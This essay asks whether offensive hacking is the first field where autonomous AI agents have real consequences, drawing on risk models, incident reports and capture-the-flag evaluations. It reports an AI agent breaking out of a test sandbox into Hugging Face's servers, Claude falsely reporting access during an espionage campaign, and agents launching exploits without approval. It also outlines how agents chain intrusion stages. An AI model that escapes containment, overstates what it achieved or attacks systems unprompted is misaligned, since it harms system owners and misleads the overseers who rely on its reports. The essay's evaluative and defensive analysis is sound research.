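# Is offensive cyber the first domain where autonomous AI has real consequences?

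## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Offensive cyber operations are attempts to break into computer systems, steal from them or disable them without the owner's consent. People did this work with software tools for decades, but since 2025 AI agents have taken over a growing part of it. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads the result and uses it to choose its next action.

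Some researchers and companies now hold that hacking is the first field in which such agents matter outside the laboratory. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* states that "Cyber is where this work becomes real first." Irregular sells security testing of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but others make related claims. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by scientific advisers to the US government, calls AI a turning point for cybersecurity and expects attackers to gain most in the near term. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) reports that experts see new models behind a rise in attacks. These two claims don't establish that cyber is the first such field, which would require comparing it with others.

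Which domain comes first matters for practical reasons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change fast but evidence about their effects comes slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. If hacking comes first, it provides early evidence of how autonomous capability turns into effects. It also shows where developers most urgently need safeguards (training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests) and where evaluators need better measurements. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities.

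Irregular adds that security teams have detailed logs, settled incident procedures and years of practice against opponents who adapt, so if they cannot contain agents, people in less visible fields will find it harder. This is a fair reason to study hacking closely, but it also means that hacking could appear to be the first domain because it is better monitored. Investigators can examine the traces of a breach afterwards, but an agent that persuades a thousand people to adopt an opinion may leave no traces that anyone collects.

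### What counts as a consequence

A high test score is not itself a real consequence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of British government testing, says that its evaluations do not capture every factor behind real-world impact. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, the ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment) that spread around the world in 2017. WannaCry relied on a single leaked hacking capability. North Korea's strategic aims, the design of the British health service's computer systems and the maturity of Bitcoin helped turn that capability into global disruption, and nobody could have inferred those factors from the leaked code.

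Which field came first depends on the kind of effect one has in mind.

A precautionary consequence occurs when a developer or government changes what it does because it judges a capability dangerous, before anyone has seen harm. Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can take over a simulated bank in an afternoon. For six months, it lets only banks' security teams use the model. No bank has lost anything, but the company has given up sales and its customers have to wait.

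*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes two real cases. In the first, Anthropic declined in April 2026 to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In the second, a US export-control directive, in force when the paper was written in July, required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two later models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. But hacking was not clearly the first domain to have this kind of consequence. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers had already added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

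A direct consequence occurs when an agent's actions change something for people outside the test or the company. If a criminal uses an agent to copy a dental clinic's patient files, the clinic and its patients are worse off, even though no national statistic changes. A direct consequence can be accidental, as when an agent strays from a test into a stranger's server. It can also be beneficial, as when an agent repairs a flaw in software used by hospitals.

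A large-scale consequence is harm or benefit big enough to show in a sector's or country's totals, such as losses or output. For example, it would be a large-scale consequence if ransomware claims from one country's hospitals tripled in a year and investigators traced most of the increase to agents.

It is hard to trace losses to autonomous AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and see the group's earlier responses. One participant put the damage from present-day attacks that include AI far above $20 billion a year, the threshold for catastrophic economic impact. The comment contains no measurement, and an attack that "includes" AI may be one in which a scammer used a chatbot to polish an email. Cybercrime was also expensive before agents existed, so only the losses that would not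 have happened without them bear on the question.

These effects need not arrive in order of size, and one can prevent another. A precaution that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed, so the field where people take precautions earliest could have few victims as a result.

### How much the agent does alone

Autonomy is how much of a task an agent completes without a person choosing or correcting its steps. Four levels are enough to describe autonomy in hacking.

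| Degree | What the person does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Plans the attack and carries it out | Answers questions, explains errors, drafts code |
| Single steps | Decides what comes next and checks each result | Executes one step on request |
| Whole attack under human direction | Names the target and the goal, steps in at a few points | Plans the stages and works through them |
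| Nobody involved | Nothing once the agent is running | Chooses the target and attacks it |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes more coarsely between two routes to harm, "uplift" and "autonomy". Uplift is how much better people do with AI than similar people do without it. Advice can do harm only through uplift, since a person still has to act on it. An agent further down the table can do harm even if its operator has learned nothing.

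Other scales divide autonomy into more levels. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts six levels from the standard scale for self-driving cars. They range from no tools, through AI that plans while humans execute, to a system that handles every security task in all conditions. In mid-2025, it called the last level aspirational and placed most real systems in the middle. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can use the same model to build an agent that asks before every command or one that never asks.

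Readers of incident reports therefore can't infer what a model is capable of from how autonomously it acted in an attack. A cautious spy may insist on approving each step even when the agent is very capable, and an impatient criminal may let a weak agent run unsupervised and fail.

News reports often use "autonomous" for a whole attack that people still direct. Irregular discusses a campaign against roughly 30 organisations that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People set the objectives and rough limits, and software built around Claude handled most of the intrusion work. They also had to return to check whether stolen credentials worked, because the model regularly reported access it did not have. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports a warning from Google's threat analysts that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but people still supply a target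 and an objective in the attacks it describes. Hackers who have become "AI agent babysitters", a phrase that accompanies Forlini's article, use AI with the same degree of autonomy.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives a strict definition for the top of the scale. An autonomous cyber weapon decides for itself which of a range of possible targets to attack and how, without a person approving each attack as it happens. A state has still authorised the weapon's deployment beforehand, but an accident can lack even that authorisation. According to SlashGear, in July 2026 AI that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exercise got out of its isolated environment and, without any person having picked the target, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

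### Why only general-purpose agents count

The question concerns agents built on general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI that can do many kinds of work instead of serving a single purpose or field. Without that limit, the answer would be no, because trading algorithms had moved markets, self-driving cars had injured people and guided weapons had killed people before any language model could operate a computer. There was also a precedent in hacking. In 1988, the Morris worm copied itself from machine to machine without human direction and infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet.

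The worm could do only what its author had written into it, so its success was no guide to what would happen in finance or medicine. A general-purpose model that breaks into a network can also write an accounting program or explain a laboratory procedure. If such a model has its first serious effects through hacking, people in those fields have reason to pay attention.

### What an intrusion consists of

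A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A vulnerability is a zero-day if no fix existed when someone first exploited it, so defenders had no days to prepare.

A patch protects a machine only once its owner installs it. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. According to SlashGear, Google's analysts found a system of several agents that made this kind of comparison, then developed and launched exploits without anyone's approval.

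The National Academies describe a basic asymmetry in which an attacker needs one working vulnerability, while defenders must secure every asset and entry point. AI can shorten the attacker's search and reduce the steps it takes. Patching is harder to speed up, because teams must coordinate and a careless change can break the system it was meant to protect.

An attack rarely consists of exploiting a single flaw. In an intrusion at an accounting firm, for example, the attacker first finds a way in, perhaps through an unpatched program, a stolen password or an employee who trusts a false message. This usually gives the attacker one ordinary account on one machine. The attacker then tries to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator, who can read and change far more than a normal user. With those rights, the attacker moves between machines, which security specialists call lateral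 movement, until reaching the server that holds the clients' records. The attacker may then copy the records, lock them for ransom or stay hidden to read new ones as they come in.

Attackers use AI more at some stages of an attack than at others. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to prepare an attack, for instance to write malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a network. Over the year, use shifted towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered. The sample includes only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, all from one company's products, so the percentages describe known misuse of Claude and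 may not hold for attackers in general.

The same analysis shows why counting techniques is a poor way to measure autonomy. The least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic found that a more durable sign of a dangerous actor was scaffolding, the software around the model that lets it chain the stages of an attack together with minimal human input. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams commonly use, had no entry for this kind of scaffolding.

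Chaining is hard because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently and with no retries. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. In practice the chance may be higher because agents can retry or look for another route, or lower because defenders can notice failed attempts. An agent can therefore be good at single steps and still fail at most whole attacks, so evaluators use two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, the agent must recover a hidden string from a deliberately flawed system. In cyber ranges, it can attempt a whole attack on a simulated network.

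### The rival candidates

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber skills, as well as on chemistry and biology, persuasion, and unaided software engineering and AI research. Bengio and colleagues also treat fraud as a separate risk. Each of these could arguably be the first domain, and the senses of consequence apply differently to each.

In biology and chemistry, precautions have come before any visible harm. A weapon needs materials and laboratory work as well as knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much these material barriers still hold people back. In fraud and persuasion, the doubt is whether the AI acts autonomously. Harm from AI-generated scams is well documented, although systematic data on its extent are scarce. But a swindler who has a model write his messages and then runs the scheme himself is using it for advice or single steps.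 AI research first affects the companies that do it. It affects outsiders later, through released models, and by then it is hard to tell which improvements an agent made.

Software engineering poses the biggest problem for the claim that offensive cyber came first. When a company ships a feature that an agent wrote, the agent has changed something for people outside the company, which meets the definition of a direct consequence. By that definition, hacking very likely did not come first. People who say it did must mean something narrower, perhaps harm, or effects on people who never agreed to have an agent act on their systems.

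## Why hacking might or might not come first

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggests that cyber may see some of AI's earliest and largest impacts. He collected nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then asked how better AI would change each one. He calls his assessments preliminary. Like most of the case for or against hacking coming first, they are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

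### The case for hacking

Hacking is wholly digital. An intrusion consists of commands and data, which a language model can read and write, whereas a model that designs a pathogen still depends on laboratory work. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) contrasts software agents with armed robots. A robot that escapes its operators' control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent needs neither and can copy itself.

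Success in hacking is often easy to check, for example by testing whether a password works or whether the intruder has gained administrator rights. Developers train models by having them attempt tasks many times and reinforcing whatever worked, which is much easier when a program can score the attempts. Lohn adds that AI attackers and defenders could practise against each other in simulation, much as earlier programs taught themselves chess and Go. During an attack, an agent can also use these checks to see that one approach has failed and try another. But an intruder can't easily check whether the defenders have noticed, or whether the stolen files are worth anything.

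Models' training data also contain large amounts of code, along with manuals and write-ups in which specialists explain how they found and exploited flaws. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 count by the security company Qualys, which found demonstration exploit code for more than 7,000 vulnerabilities and code ready for use in attacks for 206. Lohn expects this material to help most with common tasks. There is little material on new techniques, and none on those that defenders have yet to discover.

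Failed attempts usually do an attacker little harm. Defenders have less room for error, because their systems must keep running. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many sectors. AI agents that fail nine times out of ten may therefore be useful to criminals, long before agents are reliable enough for a hospital to let them change its servers.

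Once an agent works, its operator can run a thousand copies day and night, if they can afford the computing. An attacker also doesn't need anyone's permission, including the victim's, whereas a company that sells an AI doctor must satisfy regulators, insurers and patients. Lohn notes that defenders often wait for approval to buy a tool or wipe an infected machine, while criminals have few such procedures.

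Ordinary programming shares most of these features. It is digital, tests can check much of it, and models are trained on even more text about it. The structural case is therefore a reason to expect early effects in software engineering too. Hacking differs in that an attacker can use an unreliable agent against people who never agreed to it.

### What retries are worth

If an attack has 32 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure ends the attempt, a single attempt succeeds about 19% of the time (0.95³²). But the attacker can try again, and at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 88% of the time. Raising each step's chance of success to 99% nearly quadruples the success rate of a single attempt, to about 72.5%.

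Repeating only the failed step works even better than starting again. If each step fails 5% of the time and the agent may try it twice, both tries fail only 0.25% of the time (0.05²), and a single attempt at the whole task succeeds about 92% of the time. But the agent has to recognise that a step failed, and it may not. In the campaign against about 30 organisations, Claude sometimes falsely reported that it had gained access.

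The steps of an attack are probably not independent, and assuming they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. Within one attempt, successes tend to cluster. A company that neglects its web server has probably neglected its internal network too, so an agent that gets in has better than average odds of getting further. This makes a whole attack more likely to succeed than the average success rates of its steps suggest.

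Retrying an attack on the same target helps less when failures cluster, meaning that some targets resist every attempt. Suppose an agent relies on a flaw that half of all companies have fixed. It never succeeds against those companies and succeeds 39% of the time against the rest. A single attempt on a random company succeeds about 19% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts on that company succeeds is only about 50%. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. A criminal who will take any victim can try ten different companies instead, which raises the chance of at least one success to about 88%, but a spy who wants one ministry's files cannot switch targets.

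Detection can stop an attacker from retrying. Lohn points out that more attempts give defenders more chances to discover an attack, trace it and disrupt the servers behind it. Suppose each failed attempt has a fixed chance, *d*, of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of success within ten attempts is *p*(1 − *r*¹⁰)/(1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is the chance that an attempt fails unnoticed.

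| Chance that a failure alerts the defender | Success within ten attempts, 95% a step | Success within ten attempts, 99% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 96% |
| 30% | 44% | 90% |
| 50% | 32% | 84% |
| 100% | 19% | 72.5% |

If the chance of an alert is 30% and reliability is 95%, even unlimited attempts would raise the chance of success to only about 44%. An attacker facing a watchful defender therefore needs a more reliable agent rather than more copies of the same one.

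Being able to retry helps an AI agent most in finding flaws and least in moving through a closely monitored network. An agent searching for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can fail many times without anyone noticing, but once it is inside a company's network, each mistake may leave a trace. Anthropic's count of banned accounts fits this, since far more of them had used AI for preparation than for moving through a network, though preparation may simply be easier.

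### When both sides have agents

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the offence-defence balance to the study of war. If technology makes defending easier than attacking, states have less reason to attack. On land the defender usually has the advantage, and by a common rule of thumb an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Many specialists believe the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace, but Lohn finds no consensus. People also mean different things by the balance, such as what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how much inconvenience people accept to stay safe. Lohn concludes that AI will help offence in some respects and defence in others, and that no single verdict is possible.

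Defenders can buy the same models as attackers and sometimes use them better. They own the network, so they can give an agent powerful hardware and complete logs. An intruder's agent must use whatever computing power it finds on the network or send data out, and someone may notice that traffic. Small organisations could gain most, because few of them can afford an overnight security team.

Lohn uses an example to show how much the outcome depends on which flaws each side finds. A superior defensive agent fixes a million potential weaknesses, and an inferior attacking agent finds a thousand. If both draw at random from the same pool and the defender has fixed 99.9% of it, there is still about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one of the attacker's thousand remains open. But if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Real software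 probably lies somewhere in between. The closer it is to the second case, the more it matters that defenders get the best models first.

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron put the case for attackers more strongly. They argue that an agent is useful if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope (how much of an operation it covers) or sophistication, and they expect agents eventually to excel in all four. They also say that defenders no longer have the time they long relied on to install a patch after a flaw becomes known, and that the balance, which already favoured attackers, could tip completely.

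The claim that AI agents sometimes surpass elite hackers is stronger than the evidence offered for it. Several of the examples are about finding many flaws. The company XBOW, for instance, reached the top of a US leaderboard by submitting more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. That shows speed and scale, and the work was defensive.

The essay also describes four overlapping phases in which defence might gain, all of which its authors call speculation:

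1. AI makes the search for vulnerabilities easier, so more people can do it and experts can turn to harder problems.
2. Organisations turn the search into a routine operation, which the authors call "VulnOps", with tools that any company can use.
3. Software makers build discovery and repair into development, so that AI fixes flaws before a product ships.
4. Organisations find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker, producing what the authors call a self-healing network.

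Each phase requires more of institutions than the one before. By the fourth, a hospital would change a supplier's program without the supplier's approval, and somebody would have to take responsibility if the change broke a machine. Attackers don't have these constraints, which is a reason to expect them to benefit sooner, even if defenders benefit more in the end. The National Academies likewise think AI could eventually give defenders a fundamentally stronger position if investment and coordination continue. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them.

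Cybersecurity could be the first domain where autonomous AI has real consequences whether attackers or defenders win. If defenders' agents repaired most of the world's software before criminals could exploit it, autonomous AI would have had a large, beneficial effect through cybersecurity.

### From access to harm

After breaking into a system, an attacker still has to use that access. A thief has to find something valuable, get it out and persuade someone to pay. A spy has to pick out the few useful documents, and a saboteur has to understand the machinery. Dubber and Lazar, who think fully autonomous military agents are feasible, call using that access the weakest link. They cite tools that can handle each earlier stage more or less alone and conclude that the remaining problem is mainly integration. But these tools don't show that one agent can carry out all the stages in sequence, because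 small error rates compound from one stage to the next.

Attackers also have work that better hacking does not speed up. They must stay hidden, which can mean working slowly on purpose. They need servers and accounts that don't lead back to them, and criminals need to launder the proceeds. Lohn observes that a campaign remains slow if any part of it remains slow. If hacking takes 60% of a campaign's time and agents do that part ten times faster, the whole campaign still takes 46% of its former time, so it is only about twice as fast.

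Criminals can pay for help with some of these obstacles. Ransomware operators supply malicious software and a site for publishing stolen files to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks. Murray and colleagues put the operator's share at about 20% of the ransom and note that operators often handle negotiation and laundering too. A newcomer with a capable AI agent could therefore rent much of what they lack. It is unclear whether these services could handle ten times as many attacks, and more business would make them more attractive targets for the police.

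States have their own servers and specialists, but they fear retaliation. Lohn notes that a government could answer an attack on its infrastructure with sanctions, arrests or bombs. A commander may also hesitate to trust an agent to judge which actions would provoke a foreign government, since people find that hard to judge. Such concerns don't always restrain states, as the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 showed. Dubber and Lazar think competition will push states toward using agents. A state can coerce another country by threatening its power or water supply, and a small state might want an agent that could retaliate even after an enemy had cut off the state's leaders. These motives could lead states to field agents before fully testing them. But as of June 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent.

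### Splitting the risk into parts

Quantitative risk models force each of these arguments to say which number it would change. Murray and colleagues split an attack into four terms:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

They break the chance of success down further into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The model multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on: P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × P(*s*₃ | *s*₂) × … Each probability only has to be conditioned on the previous step, because an attacker who reaches any step must have completed all the earlier ones.

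One of their nine scenarios is ransomware against companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees, by skilled groups of about ten people who get in through flaws in internet-facing software. They estimate that without useful AI, 10 such groups would each make 200 attempts a year. The eight steps from first access to data theft have most likely success rates between 50% and 90%, which multiply to about 8%. They use a round 10% for the whole technical attack and assume that about 30% of successful attacks end in a payment. That gives 2,000 attempts, 200 successful attacks and 60 ransoms a year. If ransoms average the $100,000 that the groups hope for, they total $6 million a year, not counting what victims spend on recovery.

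The inputs are very uncertain. The plausible range for the number of groups runs from 1 to 40, and for attempts per group from 75 to 500. Still, the derivation of the second figure shows where autonomy would enter. Murray and colleagues reckon that an average attempt takes four to five person-days, much of it hands-on work such as gaining privileges and moving between machines. They allow six people for this work and halve the resulting number of attempts because no team is perfectly efficient, which leaves about 150 attempts a year. (They settled on 200 after considering two higher estimates.)

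If an agent did the hands-on work and each attempt needed only one person-day of supervision, the same six people could make about 750 attempts a year. Even if the agent succeeded only half as often, at 5%, they would complete about 37 attacks a year instead of 15. Autonomy can therefore increase harm by allowing more attempts, even if a smaller share succeed. It may also increase the number of attackers, because fewer of them would need hacking skills. The average harm per successful attack could fall if agents make it worthwhile to attack firms that were too small to justify a person's effort.

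The study's estimates don't fully support this. For most scenarios, the team had Claude play several cybersecurity experts and estimate how each term would change with AI. None of the four terms was the main driver across scenarios, and attempts per actor was never the largest. The simulated experts cited police attention and a shortage of infrastructure, the same bottlenecks that sceptics emphasise. With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, which were ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-tier states. The falls came partly from the method, because Claude's ranges were often narrower than the baseline's and left out its costly extremes.

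The numbers are therefore illustrations, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and they expected much larger increases than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The models also leave out any new response by defenders, which is half of the argument about offence and defence. Every scenario assumes someone who wants to attack, and the formula gives zero harm when there are no such actors. It therefore leaves out harm from an agent that strays out of a test, as happened at Hugging Face.

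### What each side predicts

The structural case and the case from bottlenecks lead to different expectations about what investigators should see as agents improve.

| What to watch | If the structural case is right | If the bottlenecks hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Successful attacks grow faster than the number of attackers, starting with small, poorly monitored targets | Failed attempts grow, but successful attacks grow much less |
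| People's role | Attackers hand over whole attacks and step in less often | Attackers use agents for preparation and run the later stages themselves |
| Losses | Payments and damage rise along with break-ins | Break-ins rise faster than payments and damage |
| Patching | Attackers exploit flaws before most owners install the fix | Defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them |
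| States | Governments let agents choose and carry out attacks on important targets | Governments use agents to find flaws and to spy, but approve destructive attacks themselves |

Rising test scores and the surge in newly discovered flaws are consistent with both sides of the dispute, so neither can settle it. Data on failed attacks would be among the most informative evidence, because it would show whether agents are getting better or only more numerous, but failed attacks are also among the hardest to count. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publicise little except their successes, that victims can report only what they detect, and that some statistics on "attempts" appear to count every phishing email or automated scan.

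## Capture-the-flag tests and the length of task AI can finish

Nobody knows how many real attacks fail, but evaluators can record every failure in a test. Much of what they know about how fast AI is improving at hacking comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which the solver works through a security problem to find a hidden string, called the flag. Security specialists created these tasks for human competitions, and evaluators later gave them to AI agents.

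Solving a CTF task has no effect outside the test, but the results can lead people to take precautions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that it measures the pace of progress to help governments prepare.

### How a CTF task works

A task's designer sets up a small system, puts a flaw in it and places the flag where only someone who exploits the flaw can read it. In an invented example, a lighthouse keeper has encrypted his diary with his own program, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so there are only 25 possible keys. The diary's last line is the flag, HERON4417. The designer puts the encrypted diary and the program on an isolated machine and tells the agent to find out how the diary ends.

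The agent can type commands and run code on that machine. It might read the program, notice how few keys there are, and write a few lines of code to try them all and pick out the one that produces English. It then submits the last line of that text, and a grading program checks whether it exactly matches the stored flag. An agent that finds the weakness but gets the wrong answer because of a mistake in its code receives no partial credit.

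Real tasks are harder but have the same design. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). A flag is easy to check and very hard to guess, so evaluators don't need a person to judge the answers. The agent gets no help, so a success also shows that it can complete the task alone, though the task usually corresponds to only one or two steps of a real attack.

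Evaluators still have to choose how many attempts an agent gets, what it learns from a wrong answer, and its token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it may read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), agents made five separate attempts at each of 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and learned whether each flag they submitted was right. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a self-funded study by Peters (2025), agents got one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, such as commands. The same agent could do much better under the first set of rules than under the second.

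### From contest puzzles to expert tasks

Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a set of 40 tasks from contests around the world. According to Peters, evaluators can rank the tasks by the fastest team's time in the original contest, which ranges from two minutes to 25 hours. In one task, contestants had to work out how a program kept track of its members and then get it to grant them administrator rights. The fastest team needed about seven and a half hours.

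AI agents soon solved most of Cybench. In an update later in 2025, Peters cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, solved about 82% of a Cybench subset on the first attempt. That rate would leave about seven of the full set's 40 tasks unsolved. Developers have since released stronger models, and Cybench is now so close to saturation that it can hardly distinguish between them. It is useful mainly as a record of how far models had come by late 2025.

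The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to expert, by the experience a person would need. AISI reports that the best models succeeded in just over 10% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about 50% by late 2025. These tasks call for less than a year of experience. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.

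An average of 50% could mean that a model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. In the second case, retrying would not help an attacker. The experience a person needs to solve a task is also a coarse measure of difficulty, because one expert-level task may take a specialist an hour and another twelve, so researchers looked for a finer scale.

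### How to calculate a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure for software engineering in 2025, and other researchers then applied it to hacking. To calculate it, researchers need to know each task's human completion time and how often the model succeeds.

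Let *p* be the AI's chance of completing a task and *t* the number of minutes a skilled person needs for it. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The method assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line each time the task doubles in length:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *a* is the logarithm of the odds of success on a one-minute task, because log₂(1) is zero. Each doubling of *t* lowers the logarithm of the odds by *b*, so a large *b* means the odds of success fall quickly as tasks get longer. Evaluators choose the *a* and *b* that best fit the model's successes and failures.

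To find the 50% horizon, set the odds to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so *b* log₂(*t*) must equal *a*, which gives

*h*₅₀ = 2^(*a*/*b*)

For the 80% horizon, set the odds to 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, which gives

*h*₈₀ = 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*)

A model with *a* = 4.8 and *b* = 0.8 has a 50% horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 2 to the power of about 4.27, or roughly 19 minutes. The same curve gives its chance of success on tasks of other lengths.

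| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% |
| 19 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 17% |
| 12 hours | 6% |

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *b*. If another model has *a* = 2.4 and *b* = 0.4, its 50% horizon is also 64 minutes, but its 80% horizon is only about 6 minutes. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may care mainly about the 50% horizon, while someone who gets one chance needs a horizon set at 80% success or higher.

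A 64-minute horizon measures how long tasks take a human, so the model itself may finish in three minutes or run for half a day. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a specialist can do in an hour. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

The straight line is also only an approximation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 software tasks and estimated how hard each one was for AI. Over most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with the time a human needs for the task, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, some of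 the fast early growth in hacking horizons took less improvement in the models than it appears to have taken.

To measure progress, researchers plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Because this growth compounds, small differences in *d* lead to large differences in the horizon over time.

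### AISI's estimates

AISI calculates horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of tasks that require an agent to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes a person about 12 hours. To make results comparable across models, AISI uses a simple agent and limits it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

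In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in one year and 8 in two, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9 in one year and 34 in two.

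AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but part of the difference may come from the periods measured. The 8-month figure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI gave as an upper bound, describes growth from early 2023 to mid-2025. The 4.7-month figure leaves out the slower progress before reasoning models. Dropping any single model leaves the 4.7-month figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

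Two models then exceeded the trend. Claude Mythos Preview completed the suite's six longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Such high scores make the horizon hard to calculate, because the formula estimates it from the task length at which a model goes from succeeding to failing. If a model never fails, the fit keeps improving as *a* grows and the estimated horizon has no upper limit. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons.

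Six tasks are also too few to show how reliable a model is on long tasks in general. A model that can solve 80% of all eight-to-twelve-hour tasks of this kind would solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and one that can solve only 61% would still do so about 5% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same six tasks do not help, because only new tasks can show whether the six were unusually easy for AI. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

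The most recent horizon estimates therefore date from a time when the tests were already running out of sufficiently hard tasks. AISI's list of posts includes no newer estimate through October 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart for software ends with Claude Mythos in May. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the rate of progress since April 2026 "striking", but AISI based that judgement on a simulated company network rather than CTF tasks.

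### The estimates by Peters and Lyptus Research

Peters applied METR's method to hacking before AISI published its doubling times. He combined five sets of tasks, 552 in total, ranging from terminal commands that take an expert a second or so to the longest problems in Cybench, and tested models released between 2019 and June 2025. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months across those releases, and the best model's was six minutes.

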